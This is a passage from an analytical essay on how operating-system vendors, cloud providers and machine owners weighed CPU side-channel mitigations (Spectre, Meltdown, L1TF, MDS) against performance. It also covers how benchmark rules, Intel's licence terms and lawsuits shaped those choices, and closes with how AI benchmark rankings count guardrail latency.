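The patch didn't change the default behavior. Its documentation describes the default as suiting people who don't want an upgrade to surprise them by disabling SMT, or who have other ways to avoid attacks between threads. Disabling SMT could suddenly reduce a machine's capacity by a noticeable amount, while its owner would probably never notice the exposure from leaving SMT on.

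The option also made opting out much easier. Before it, someone chasing speed had to learn which mitigations a chip used and what each option was called. Afterwards, one short phrase worked on Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM mainframe and PowerPC machines, and went on working as developers attached later mitigations to it. An owner who added it in 2019 to recover the speed lost to Meltdown could therefore be declining protection against flaws that nobody had yet discovered. (Linux has since added finer controls that group mitigations by the kind of attack they block.)

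### The 2021 change

In November 2020 Andrea Arcangeli, also of Red Hat, proposed narrowing the default again in *RFC: default to spec_store_bypass_disable=prctl spectre_v2_user=prctl* (Arcangeli, 2020). Sandboxed programs would no longer get STIBP or the mitigation for speculative store bypass automatically, but would have to request them like all other programs.

He made his case in the patch description, which a Canonical engineer later reposted as *x86: change default to spec_store_bypass_disable=prctl spectre_v2_user=prctl* (Arcangeli, 2022). His main argument concerned MDS, a buffer-reading attack made public some months after the STIBP episode. If SMT is on, a sandboxed program on a vulnerable chip can use MDS to read data from other programs and even from the kernel, even with STIBP active. Turning SMT off prevents this, but then the core has no second thread for STIBP to guard against.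 STIBP adds little in either case, and Arcangeli called it "a very expensive window dressing".

He also argued that this default did not apply the store-bypass mitigation to the programs that most needed it. The mitigation was intended mainly for OpenJDK, the standard free version of Java, which compiles code as it runs. But OpenJDK didn't use seccomp, and its developers had decided against requesting the mitigation. The most common tools for running containers did use seccomp, but they had already opted out.

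Arcangeli's last argument was that the default made some cloud customers less safe. Once a virtual machine started a sandboxed program, its kernel wrote to the register that controls these protections. After that, the hypervisor had to read the register every time the virtual machine handed back control, which was slow. He said most public clouds other than Google's avoided the slowdown by hiding the register from their customers. That also took away IBPB, which would not have slowed the provider's hypervisor, so customers couldn't fully protect their own machines even with SMT off.

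This is a much better case than the one against STIBP in 2018 because it identifies particular programs and gaps. But the main argument depends on an earlier compromise. STIBP gave little real protection on a default Linux machine because the default left SMT on despite MDS, a risk developers had accepted for speed. The argument also doesn't cover AMD chips, which were never vulnerable to MDS but got the new default too. And it doesn't cover IBPB, which the patch also stopped issuing automatically for sandboxed programs, and which is still useful when SMT is off. For attacks between ordinary programs, Arcangeli relied on other obstacles, such as randomised memory addresses and separate process namespaces, which hide programs from one another.

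Kees Cook, a kernel security developer, sent the change to Torvalds on 1 November 2021 for Linux 5.16. Cook had made sandboxing the trigger for the store-bypass mitigation in *x86/speculation* (Cook, 2018). Cook (2021) now called that default conservative, and wrote in *seccomp updates for v5.16-rc1* that owners had had time to adjust their own defences and that relief for sandboxed programs was "long overdue". The change could make Firefox faster on every chip in Behrens's study.

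Linux distributions, the packaged versions that most people install, did not all follow at once. In October 2022 the kernel developer Thadeu Cascardo rejected a proposal to apply the same patch to Ubuntu's long-term releases, although that month's ordinary Ubuntu release already had the new default. In *NACK*, Cascardo (2022) wanted to hear first from the people responsible for snapd and LXD, two programs that run other software in isolation, because nobody had shown that these programs would request protection where they needed it. Whonix, a distribution for people with strong privacy needs, already forced the store-bypass mitigation on for every program. A developer in the project's forum thread, *spectre / meltdown mitigation defaults changed*, called the proposed default weaker and thought Whonix users could tolerate the slowdown.

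### Windows clients and servers

Microsoft's defaults differed mainly by product. On desktops and laptops, the 2018 updates turned on the mitigations for both Spectre variants and Meltdown. On Windows Server, the same updates installed the code, but administrators had to enable much of it themselves, after testing.

Microsoft's guidance for servers has administrators enable mitigations by writing two numbers into the registry, the Windows database of settings, and restarting the machine. Each mitigation has its own value, and administrators who want several must combine the values correctly. On a host for virtual machines, they must also add a third setting and, once the firmware is up to date, shut down every virtual machine completely before the restart.

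The status table in that guidance, last revised in April 2024, gives these defaults:

| Flaw | Server 2016 and earlier | Server 2019 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 1 | On, with no way to disable it | On, with no way to disable it |
| Spectre variant 2 | Off | Off |
| Meltdown | Off | On |
| Speculative store bypass | Off | Off |
| MDS and two later families of buffer leaks | Off | On |
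| Branch history injection (CVE-2022-0001) | Off | Off |

The entry for variant 2 is doubtful because Microsoft's companion guide, *KB4457951*, describes the mitigation as enabled by default on Server 2019. An administrator who relied on either page alone could be wrong about which protections are active on a machine. Microsoft offers a script that reports them.

Microsoft doesn't say why it treats servers differently. Lost throughput matters more on a busy server than on a laptop, and a server usually has an administrator who can make the choice. Many servers also run only their owner's software, so an attacker has no easy way to run code on them. But the same default applies to the servers that Microsoft lists as at increased risk: hosts for virtual machines, machines that many people log into remotely, and anything that runs untrusted code. If their administrators miss the guidance, these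 servers stay exposed.

The table also shows defaults becoming stricter. The fixes for Meltdown and MDS are off by default in older versions of Windows Server and on from Windows Server 2019 onward. Microsoft changed the default only in the new version, so customers encountered any slowdown when they were already moving to new software.

Instability, as well as slowdowns, led vendors to hold back a mitigation. In January 2018 Intel found that its first microcode update for variant 2 made some machines restart unexpectedly, which risked losing or corrupting data. On 22 January it told customers to stop installing the update. Microsoft then released an emergency patch for desktops and servers whose only function was to turn off the variant 2 mitigation.

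Microsoft reached much the same position as Linux on attacks between threads. Some customers may have to disable Hyper-Threading to be fully safe from L1TF and MDS, and Microsoft leaves that decision to them. It advises against disabling it on newer systems that don't use certain isolation features, partly because its hypervisor can now schedule virtual machines in a way that blocks these attacks.

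Windows desktops got the original Spectre and Meltdown fixes automatically, but the later fix for branch history injection is off by default on all Windows systems, including desktops. Intel disclosed the flaw in March 2022, and Microsoft published the registry values for the fix in April 2024. gHacks' *Microsoft publishes new Registry security mitigation for Intel processors (Spectre)* gives performance as the likely reason the fix is off, but this is the outlet's inference. Microsoft itself says only that enabling mitigations may affect performance.

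### Ubuntu and Intel graphics

In June 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided to remove a set of Spectre mitigations from its build of Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use an Intel graphics chip for general calculation. The change would probably start with Ubuntu 25.10, and Canonical expected it to increase speed by up to 20%.

The change affected only programs that use the graphics chip through two interfaces, OpenCL and Level Zero, so it was narrower than many headlines suggested. PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute* points out that no game uses either interface. The kernel's own protections stayed on. The 20% figure was a maximum, and Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025) notes that benchmarks were still to come when the plan became public.

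Canonical said the kernel already dealt with Spectre, so a second layer of protection in the graphics software no longer improved security enough to justify the lost speed. Its security team and Intel's had agreed on this. Intel had already been distributing its own builds of the software without the mitigations. That is some reassurance, because Intel knows the hardware best and had made the same choice, but it also means that some users had lost the protection earlier with little public discussion.

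The argument holds only while the kernel's protections are working. Canonical planned a warning for people running modified kernels that lack the patches. But an owner can also start a fully patched kernel with mitigations=off, and that machine may now have neither layer of protection.

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) supported the decision in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, writing that these attacks are difficult to carry out and rarely yield useful data, and that attackers have much easier methods. Several of his readers disagreed. One objected that the judgement holds only if researchers have already found all the attacks of this kind, when new ones had kept appearing since 2018. Another listed the proposal's own admissions, including that removing the mitigations might open "an unknown avenue for attack" or expose some other bug they had been hiding,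 and asked, "They call this security?" Khan mentions the same risk in *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance*, but adds that nobody had reported such an attack on Intel's integrated graphics.

### The record of real attacks

Torvalds dismissed the threat behind STIBP as "a theoretical issue", and the Ubuntu proposal mentioned that there were "no known exploits". The lack of known attacks helps make almost any relaxation seem reasonable, even when the written justification gives a different reason, as in Arcangeli's patch.

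Vendors' public statements support the claim. Microsoft says in its server guidance that it has received no information that anyone used these flaws to attack customers, and it says the same about Spectre variant 2 in particular. Researchers have repeatedly shown that the attacks work, though, in August 2026 even on a machine with its default Spectre variant 2 defences on. Microsoft's statement covers only what reached the company, and it doesn't describe any search for attacks that victims had missed.

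A victim could easily miss a Spectre or Meltdown attack. As one of Schneier's readers objected, "If we don't look we can not know." Such an attack reads data without changing any files, and its traces in the cache disappear as soon as other programs use the space. If a stolen password later turns up in a break-in, investigators may be unable to tell that it came from a side channel.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before considering any reports, that attackers are using these flaws, and let *d* be the chance that somebody would have noticed and reported it if they were. Then, given that there are no reports:

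probability of attacks = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p* is 20%. If victims and investigators would notice nine times out of ten, the absence of reports lowers the probability to about 2%. If they would notice only one time in ten, the probability falls to just over 18%, so the absence of reports is almost no evidence. Nobody has a good estimate of *d*, but it is probably low for an attack that leaves so few traces, at least when a careful attacker has few targets. A large criminal campaign would be harder to hide, so the absence of reports is better evidence against that.

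The mitigations may also partly explain the lack of attacks. Most desktops have had the main ones since 2018, and an attacker has little reason to develop an attack that fails on most targets. The lack of attacks on protected machines therefore doesn't show that removing the protection would be safe. Unprotected machines would be a better test, and there must be many of them, given the defaults on older versions of Windows Server and the Linux machines that still run SMT on vulnerable chips. But if their owners chose well, strangers can't run code on most of these machines, so attackers couldn't have used a side channel on them anyway.

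Schneier's argument that attackers have easier methods is stronger than the absence of reported attacks, because it explains why attackers would avoid side channels even if nobody were looking for such attacks. It is convincing for home computers, where an attacker who can already run an ordinary program can usually open the owner's files directly instead of extracting them a byte at a time. The main exception is the browser, which constantly runs code from strangers, but browser makers have added their own defences. gHacks also considers the risk to home PCs mostly negligible but thinks the protection may be critical for organisations.

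In principle, a default is also easy to reverse. If attacks appeared, developers could turn a mitigation back on in the next update, and Linux developers reworked the STIBP default in under two weeks. But an update can't recover secrets that have already leaked, and it doesn't reach systems that have stopped receiving updates, like those on the 4.18 series.

The case for relaxing mitigations is weakest on machines that strangers share. A customer who rents a virtual machine is allowed to run any code on the provider's hardware, so an attacker who rents one has already completed the hardest step, which is getting code to run on the target's machine. Other customers' data is behind a barrier that ordinary programs can't cross, so the attacker has fewer easy alternatives to a side-channel attack.

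## What cloud providers and machine owners chose

Whether a mitigation stayed on depended largely on who else could run code on the machine. Cloud companies charge strangers to run code on their machines. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* quotes speakers at a 2025 hacker conference who described the business as "remote code execution as a service". The owner of a machine that runs only trusted software can often remove a protection without putting anyone else at risk.

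### Two layers of protection

A tenant is a customer whose programs share a physical machine with other customers' programs. Each tenant usually rents a virtual machine with its own kernel, and the provider's hypervisor runs underneath and keeps the virtual machines apart. Emptying the L1 cache before the hypervisor runs a tenant's virtual machine protects the other tenants but slows that tenant somewhat. A malicious tenant would decline such measures if it could, so the provider has to apply them to everyone.

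KPTI in a tenant's own kernel only stops the tenant's programs from reading that kernel's memory. If the tenant turns KPTI off, the hypervisor still protects other tenants.

| What an attacker tries to read | Who bears the risk | Who controls the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Another virtual machine, or the hypervisor | Other tenants and the provider | The provider |
| The kernel or another program in the same virtual machine | The tenant | The tenant |
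| Data of another user of a service that the tenant runs | The tenant's own customers | The tenant |

AWS's *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, describes the same division of responsibility. Amazon had secured its hypervisors, and customers had to update the kernels in their own virtual machines. Customers of its managed databases mostly did not need to act, because each virtual machine ran only one customer's database and nobody could run other code there.

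The last row of the table is awkward because a tenant who lets outsiders run code in effect becomes a small cloud provider. For L1TF, Google's *Product Status* urged customers with several tenants inside one virtual machine to patch that machine promptly. For MDS, Google told some customers whose container clusters mixed trusted and untrusted work to disable Hyper-Threading as well. Microsoft's Azure also leaves part of the choice to tenants. According to Microsoft's *Guidance for mitigating silicon based micro-architectural and speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities*, some protections inside a Linux virtual machine are off by default, and a customer who wants Hyper-Threading off has to ask support.

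### January 2018

The big providers knew about the flaws months before the public did. Google began patching its servers in September 2017 and finished by December, according to *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance* (Treynor Sloss, 2018). For several months, the only remedy for Spectre variant 2 seemed to be disabling processor features, which slowed many applications considerably and made one program's speed depend on what other programs on the same core were doing. Google's engineers then developed retpoline, which had almost no effect on speed in their tests.

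Treynor Sloss reports that Google received no support tickets about the updates. This is only limited evidence that the updates had little effect on performance, because customers did not yet know about the flaws. Someone whose server slowed by a few percent in October had little reason to blame a security patch.

Microsoft had updated most of Azure by the time of the disclosure. On 3 January it ended the period when some customers could choose their restart time, and that afternoon it began rebooting the remaining virtual machines. It expected most customers to notice no slowdown and pointed those with slower networking to a free feature that would help.

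Amazon also patched all its hosts, but Intel's new microcode crashed a small number of virtual machines, so Amazon soon deactivated parts of it on the affected platforms. It said those parts protected against theoretical forms of variant 2, and it planned to restore the protection once Intel supplied a better version. Amazon made this decision for its customers, as it had with the original patch.

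Some of those customers had already noticed the patches. Epic Games, the maker of the online game *Fortnite*, blamed login failures on its cloud providers' Meltdown updates and published a chart of processor use on one of its back-end services. Warren, a technology journalist, read the chart as showing a rise of roughly 20%. Engadget (2018) pointed out that Epic had little choice but to accept the slowdown.

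Processor use rose by about half at a company that ran the Cassandra database on Amazon's servers. Steinmaurer (2018), in *Meltdown/Spectre Linux patch*, noted that the company had not yet patched its own production machines, so the likely cause was Amazon's changes to its hypervisor, which customers cannot undo. A customer of the database company Aerospike saw its processor use rise from 30% to 50% of capacity after Amazon's changes. In Aerospike's own tests, patching the virtual machine's kernel as well made no further difference.

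*Spectre/Meltdown patches had a significant impact on SolarWinds's AWS infrastructure* (Paganini, 2018) reports that the monitoring company SolarWinds measured a jump in CPU use of roughly 25% on an older type of Amazon virtual machine. The increase may not have lasted, since *Meltdown/Spectre fixes made AWS CPUs cry, says SolarWinds* suggests that a second fix restored normal service.

People with large slowdowns were the most likely to publish their measurements, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical customer. Datadog had to add machines to one of its own database clusters, but the average increase in processor use across its customers was small. Hosts in the 99th percentile for time spent in the kernel lost an extra 4 to 5% of their total processor capacity. Amazon likewise said it saw no meaningful effect on "the overwhelming majority" of workloads.

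### Who paid for the lost capacity

Cloud customers often pay by the hour or second, so they pay more when a job takes longer. The Register's *Amazon* (2018) said they could optimise their software or move to a larger, more expensive virtual machine. Neowin's *Amazon AWS customers see slowdown after Meltdown patch* quotes an Amazon employee who recommended newer machine types or a different size. Customers with spare capacity could absorb the slowdown without buying anything. Aerospike's customer, whose servers were still half idle, apparently could do this.

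Amazon told GeekWire (2018) that its engineers had helped affected customers tune their applications and had prevented significant changes to their costs in almost every case. But none of the three big providers would tell GeekWire what they planned to do for customers whose costs had gone up.

The head of Infinitely Virtual, a smaller cloud provider in Los Angeles, expected Intel to replace equipment or pay a rebate, and threatened to stop buying its chips otherwise. Such threats may have had limited force. *Cloud companies consider Intel rivals after security flaws found* (Rodriguez and Nellis, 2018) reports that Intel's chips ran 98% of data centre operations, and that providers considered it too complex to replace those already installed.

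The providers kept the protections on, but their customers bore part of the slowdown, so January 2018 is only a limited test of how much speed a provider will give up for its customers' safety. L1TF was a harder test because the simplest remedy that looked complete, turning SMT off, would have taken away capacity that the providers sell.

Turning SMT off leaves a cloud provider that sells threads with half as many to sell, even if throughput falls by only a fifth. For example, one of Amazon's standard virtual machines has 16 virtual processors, which are the 16 threads of eight physical cores. With SMT off, those cores run only eight threads.

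### Core scheduling

Core scheduling lets two threads share a core only if they trust each other, so that SMT can stay on. Microsoft (2018) explained its version on the day L1TF became public. The older scheduler in its hypervisor, Hyper-V, assigned work to each thread separately, and could put two customers on one core at the same time. The newer one works like this:

1. It groups the virtual processors of each virtual machine into virtual cores that match the physical ones.
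2. It gives a whole physical core to one virtual core. Both threads then belong to the same customer, who gains nothing by spying from one on the other.
3. If a virtual machine can use only one thread, the other stays idle. The scheduler doesn't lend it to another customer.
4. Before the core passes to a different virtual machine, the hypervisor empties the L1 cache.

This leaves a gap because an interrupt can send one thread into the hypervisor while the other is still running the customer's code. A malicious customer might then use L1TF to read whatever the hypervisor brings into the shared cache. The hypervisor could stop the second thread each time, but that would slow the machine significantly.

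Microsoft instead gave the hypervisor a separate address space for each virtual processor. While handling one customer's request, the hypervisor can reach only that customer's data, so it cannot bring anyone else's into the cache. This design also saves time because it empties the cache only when a core switches to a different virtual machine. The simpler remedy empties it at every return to a virtual machine, possibly many thousands of times a second.

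When MDS followed in May 2019, Microsoft left Hyper-Threading on and needed only two main changes, which Microsoft's brucesherwin (2019) describes in *5/14*. The hypervisor now also cleared the small buffers that MDS attacks read whenever a core passed from one customer to another, and it always wiped sensitive data from its own memory before returning control to a customer.

Microsoft called the effect on performance in Azure negligible, but its *About Hyper-V hypervisor scheduler type selection* warns that the idle threads in step 3 reduce a host's total capacity. Azure may have few virtual machines that leave a thread idle compared with another company's servers. Microsoft still made the core scheduler the default in Windows Server 2019.

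Amazon separates customers more strictly. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that most of its virtual machines keep the same physical cores for as long as they run. Cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on a core, but two customers never use it at the same time, and the hypervisor clears the previous customer's traces at each change. Amazon said it had updated every host by the time it published its L1TF and MDS bulletins. DigitalOcean's *A Message About Intel’s Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) Vulnerability* (2019) confirms that this smaller provider also updated its whole fleet. It finished on 6 June 2019, three weeks after the MDS disclosure, because some servers had to wait for Intel's microcode.

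A customer who dislikes the risk can pay Amazon for a server with no other customers on it, but that server still has the protections. Amazon and Google both told the researchers who developed a later attack that their single-customer servers use the same hardware and software as the shared ones.

### What core scheduling left exposed

That attack, L1TF Reloaded, became public in August 2025. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, rented virtual machines on older Intel chips at both companies, with permission, and set up other virtual machines of their own as victims. They used the gap that Microsoft had closed in 2018:

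1. On one thread, the attacker asks the hypervisor for a service and supplies an out-of-range index. The hypervisor briefly runs ahead, as in a Spectre attack, and loads a victim's data into the L1 cache.
2. On the core's other thread, which core scheduling has given to the same attacker, a second program uses L1TF to read the cache before the hypervisor can empty it.

Hertogh and colleagues took an average of 15 hours to steal a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud, with no prior knowledge of the victim or Google's private software. On Amazon's cloud they could read only harmless data belonging to the host, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its address space. Google paid a bounty of over $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had awarded, and added address space isolation to its hypervisor.

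Google was answerable to its customers throughout, yet it left them exposed to L1TF, a flaw that had been publicly known for seven years. A complete software fix would have required disabling the hardware feature that translates virtual machines' addresses, and running without it is far too slow. Providers instead chose a combination of mitigations that blocked the known attacks. Linux developers had considered the remaining gap and doubted that anyone could exploit it in practice.

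The experiment also gives some evidence that victims would not notice such an attack, because both companies reported that the monitoring on their production servers had detected none of it. This is only one research team and two companies, but it suggests that the chance of detection is low, so the lack of reported attacks on clouds is not very reassuring.

### Turning SMT off

Google chose differently for its Chromebook laptops. In May 2019 it disabled Hyper-Threading by default in ChromeOS 74, but let users turn it back on. OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, also disabled SMT by default. VMware, whose hypervisor many companies run in their own data centres, offered a scheduler that stopped mutually untrusted virtual machines from sharing a core, but administrators had to enable it.

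The different choices make sense given what each machine does. A Chromebook spends much of its time running code from web pages, and its owner seldom needs every thread. VMware's customers include companies that run only their own virtual machines, so a compulsory scheduler would have reduced capacity on many servers with no hostile tenants. But when the protection is optional, a server with untrusted tenants stays exposed unless its administrator turns it on.

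CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made both choices in the same data centre. Lüders (2018) reports in *L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF)*, a presentation on CERN's response, that turning SMT off reduced performance by 20% on a physics computing benchmark. CERN trusted the virtual machines on its physics servers, so it installed the new kernel there and left SMT on. It did not necessarily trust every virtual machine on its general computing servers, so it decided to turn SMT off there. It expected little slowdown on those servers because they usually ran short of memory before processor time.

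CERN made an exception for one group of service machines, with 24 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, that ran into performance problems. It kept SMT on there until it understood the cause. CERN accepted a risk on these machines that it had rejected on otherwise similar servers, because they were already slowing down while the attack was still hypothetical.

### Owners with a machine to themselves

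People who play games on their own computers had little to gain from removing the Meltdown patch. The Register expected casual desktop users and gamers to notice no slowdown, while machines that used disks and networks heavily might slow by up to 30%. The patch affected *Fortnite* players mainly through Epic's servers, whose protections they did not control.

Database operators had a stronger motive. Thumbsticks (2018) quotes an early test in which KPTI slowed the PostgreSQL database by 17% at best and 23% at worst. The test repeated a query that only returns the number 1, so the database did very little work between kernel calls. A normal mix of queries would probably slow down less.

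Aerospike tested its database on unshared physical servers. In one test, KPTI added 16 microseconds to each request, or 5%. In another, with the machine slightly busier, it added 150 microseconds, or 20%. Aerospike recommended installing the patches, but told customers with dedicated servers that they might consider switching KPTI off temporarily if their data did not identify people. It reasoned that an attacker would first have to break into the network and get an account on the machine.

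The same reasoning applies to that limit as to the cloud. If a database holds personal records, the people they describe bear much of the risk, and the operator has to answer to them. Even for other data, the advice is sound only if no intruder gets in, because KPTI is most useful after a minor break-in, when an intruder has an ordinary account.

Data on slowdowns can't show how many owners took such advice. The average kernel load that Datadog tracked returned to normal nine days after the disclosure. Datadog presumed that better patches were responsible, but owners who switched KPTI off would have lowered the average too. Measuring how many did so would require checking the settings on a representative sample of machines and separating deliberate opt-outs from machines that were never patched, didn't need the repair or came with it switched off. The claim that single-user machines widely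 lost their protections therefore rests on advice and individual cases rather than a measured rate.

### The pattern and its exceptions

With that caveat, protections held best where whoever controlled them had to answer to someone else for a leak. Operators were most likely to drop them when they bore both the slowdown and the risk themselves, as on CERN's physics servers or a dedicated database machine. Chromebooks are an exception. Their owners bear both, but the supplier, which has its own reputation to protect, turned the protection on by default.

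Cloudflare, a network company, is an exception in the other direction. Its Workers service can run several customers' small programs in a single process, with no kernel or hypervisor boundary between them. This avoids the overhead of a separate process for each program. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a Spectre attack that stole a login token from another program on the service at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times faster than earlier attacks. At that speed, stealing a 200-byte token takes a little over two minutes.

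A known defence for this kind of service monitors the processor's counters for signs of a Spectre attack and moves each suspicious program into its own process. The attackers hid those signs by generating extra activity, and kept one run of their program going for more than 20 hours. Cloudflare found no indication that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

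## Benchmarks and the pressure to look fast

A buyer comparing two servers can easily look up how fast each one is. Finding out how well each resists side-channel attacks is much harder, and no single number expresses it. If a mitigation lowers the published speed, the maker gives up visible performance for protection that buyers mostly can't see.

Suppose two makers sell identical servers that score 100 on a benchmark, and a mitigation lowers the score by 5%. If only one maker tests with the mitigation on, its server scores 95 and appears slower than the other's. That maker has a reason to turn the mitigation off for its own tests. If it does, both servers score 100 and neither maker has an advantage, but buyers see speeds that no protected machine will reach. If both had tested with the mitigation on, they would have tied at 95, and neither would have lost sales to the other.

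Published speed figures can also help a protection. If everyone tests machines with the protection on, a maker that cuts the speed loss from 5% to 2% gets 98% of unprotected speed, while an otherwise equal rival gets 95%. Even the STIBP dispute, which ended with a weaker default, led a Linux maintainer to promise speed figures for every later mitigation.

### Intel's microcode licence

In August 2018 Intel released microcode updates under a licence that forbade users to "publish or provide any Software benchmark or comparison test results". The open-source programmer Bruce Perens pointed out in *Intel Publishes Microcode Security Patches, No Benchmarking Or Comparison Allowed!* that a processor's microcode runs for every instruction. The clause therefore seemed to cover any speed test on an updated chip, even one of the owner's own software.

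Perens expected the fixes to slow processors by perhaps 5% to 10%. He thought companies with many servers had a right to know about the slowdown, and that owners needed the figures to decide whether to install the update.

The licence also held up the fix for users of the Linux distribution Debian, which did not pass the update on to them. PC Gamer's *Intel catches heat for CPU benchmarking clause, responds to complaints* attributes this to the benchmark clause, while bit-tech's *Intel backtracks on benchmark-banning microcode licence* attributes it to wording that effectively prevented Debian from distributing the update. The second explanation fits the licence better, because other clauses restricted copying the microcode and making it available to third parties.

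Intel gave way within days and dropped its ban on benchmarks. TechPowerUp's *Intel Updates Microcode License Deleting "No-Benchmarks" Clause* (2018) reported the new, much shorter licence on 24 August. Imad Sousou of Intel said the company had simplified the terms to make updates easier to distribute. This did not explain the ban, and bit-tech noted that Intel had given no reason for it.

A lasting ban would have hidden good results as well as bad ones. Many mitigations slow ordinary programs very little, and independent measurements are the most convincing way to show it. Without them, an owner deciding whether to keep a mitigation would have had only rumours and the maker's assurances.

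### What Phoronix contributed

The clause would have stopped Phoronix, among other sites, from publishing benchmarks. Phoronix tested each machine with mitigations on and off, and retested as the software changed. Larabel (2018), in *Core i9 9900K Spectre Meltdown Mitigations*, tested a new Intel desktop chip in October 2018 and labelled one set of results "Default Mitigations", the settings most owners would have. Larabel (2019), in *Linux 5.0 Spectre Meltdown Benchmarks Intel/AMD*, covered chips from Intel and AMD in March 2019.

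Each set of results comes with a command that lets readers run the same tests on their own machines. The testing software also records the hardware, which can expose mistakes. In the 2019 data, one machine is labeled an Intel Core i9-7980XE, but the software detected a 7960X.

The software can also record the status of each mitigation. One Intel machine that ran a set of NASA benchmarks had mitigations for Meltdown and both original Spectre variants, and SMT was turned off. It was still vulnerable to speculative store bypass, and to MDS because it lacked the microcode that clears the buffers. Anyone comparing its speed with another machine's can see which protections were slowing it down.

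Phoronix chooses its own tests, and a large slowdown makes a better headline than a small one. For its article on the "brutal" impact of the LVI mitigation, it tested a protection that developers have to enable themselves.

### SPEC's disclosure rule

Makers publish many of their own server results through SPEC, a non-profit corporation that maintains standard benchmarks. SPEC CPU 2017, which SPEC retired on 17 November 2026 in favour of a successor, contains 43 benchmarks of heavy computation. The company submitting a result, called the test sponsor, runs the tests itself, and SPEC only reviews the submission against its rules.

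After Spectre and Meltdown, SPEC added a disclosure rule to CPU 2017 and eight other benchmarks. The sponsor must answer three questions in the notes to each result: whether the system "as tested and documented" is protected against Meltdown, Spectre variant 1 and Spectre variant 2. SPEC defines the answers strictly:

| Answer | Meaning | What SPEC may do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The tested system has the mitigation as of the publication date | Review the result as usual |
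| No | The system lacks the mitigation, or the sponsor has switched it off, even partly | Ask for evidence that the maker supports this configuration |
| NA | The flaw does not affect the system | Ask for proof, such as a public statement from the maker |

A sponsor therefore can't install a patch, disable it for the test and still answer "Yes". In the earlier example, the maker that tested without protection would still score 100, but its result page would show a "No" that competitors could point out to buyers. SPEC also requires that the vendor support and recommend the tested configuration for programs other than the benchmark, which rules out a special setup that no customer should run.

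This removes much of the gain from testing without protections, but the rule doesn't change the score, so a buyer who sorts a table by speed and never opens the notes will still see the unprotected machine on top. The sponsor also supplies the answers, and SPEC doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

SPEC's three questions also don't cover flaws found later. For the machine that ran the NASA benchmarks, the answer to all three would probably be "Yes", even though it was vulnerable to MDS. SPEC says it chose the flaws that interested readers most and may change the list. It does not add the answers to older results, so a 2017 score may appear beside a newer one with no indication that the two are not comparable.

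The temptation to cheat on CPU 2017 was small because mitigations hardly slow computing-heavy programs, as Behrens found. The rule probably matters more for the other benchmarks it covers, which include tests of file storage and virtual machines.

Chip makers work hard to raise their benchmark scores. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* describes an Intel compiler with an optimization based on advance knowledge of one program in CPU 2017, which made that program run faster. SPEC was able to attach a warning to more than 2,600 results because sponsors must document the software they use, but the inflated scores were already public.

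### Lawsuits over lost speed

In principle, courts could also hold a chipmaker liable for speed lost to a later patch. Owners of Intel chips have sought this in two large American class actions, with little success.

The first case followed Spectre and Meltdown. Intel had learned of the flaws in mid-2017 and kept them secret until early 2018, as companies normally do while they prepare repairs. According to Inside Privacy's *Court dismisses class claims related to cyber vulnerability embargo*, some claims survived three attempts at dismissal. The most promising claim was that Intel had prolonged the secrecy to keep selling vulnerable chips through the 2017 holiday season. The court then found that the plaintiffs had disavowed this theory and were complaining only of sales during a normal period of secrecy. In July 2022, it dismissed the remaining claims.

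The second concerned Downfall, a flaw linked to AVX, a set of instructions that process many values at once. In *Smith v. Intel* (2023), buyers alleged that Intel had known of the problem since 2018 and ignored warnings about these instructions, and that its fix slowed their processors by up to 50% in everyday tasks. The 50% is the plaintiffs' own upper figure, so it is weak evidence of the loss on a typical machine.

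A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in August 2024 but allowed the buyers to amend it. They filed again the next month and added claims under the laws of Oregon, Kansas, Illinois and Minnesota. According to Courthouse News' *Intel ducks class action false advertising claims over slow CPUs*, the judge then dismissed all the nationwide claims for good, on two grounds:

- The buyers had shown only a "tenuous, speculative connection" between their purchases and anything Intel had published, so they could not prove that they had relied on a false statement.
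- To win on the claim that Intel had hidden a defect, they had to show that the defect was central to what a processor does. A slower chip still works, so they failed here too.

The four states' claims survived because Intel had not argued against them properly. The judge told the plaintiffs to decide whether to pursue those claims or accept a judgment they could appeal.

The first ground suggests that precise speed claims may carry more legal risk than general advertising, since a buyer who chose a chip because of a published score could more easily prove having relied on it. The second ground makes it hard for buyers to recover anything when a security patch only slows a product down.

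### What AI testers publish

AI companies compete on public rankings too. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, explains in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one capability score, the Intelligence Index. It also publishes each model's price, speed, cost per task and delay before the first token. For models that reason before they answer, it measures the delay before the answer begins.

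Artificial Analysis measures speed by sending the same prompts to every provider's service every six hours. A guardrail that delays a request raises the time to the first token, and since 3 November 2026 it has also lowered the listed output speed. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* now defines output speed as covering the whole request, including the initial wait. For example, a model that delivers a 500-token answer in 5 seconds has an output speed of 100 tokens a second. If a check holds up the prompt for half a second, the answer takes 5.5 seconds and the listed speed falls to 91 tokens a second.

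Users of some models would not notice a half-second guardrail check. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a 231.55-second delay before Anthropic's leading model starts answering at the highest effort setting, so the check would add about 0.2%. The model ranks first of 74 on capability but 72nd of 73 on time per task and last on cost. Its customers are evidently willing to wait, and a slightly faster guardrail would hardly change its ranking.

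The pressure is probably stronger among companies that host the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. These companies sell nearly identical answers and compete largely on price and speed, so a provider that adds a guardrail risks looking slower or more expensive than one that doesn't.

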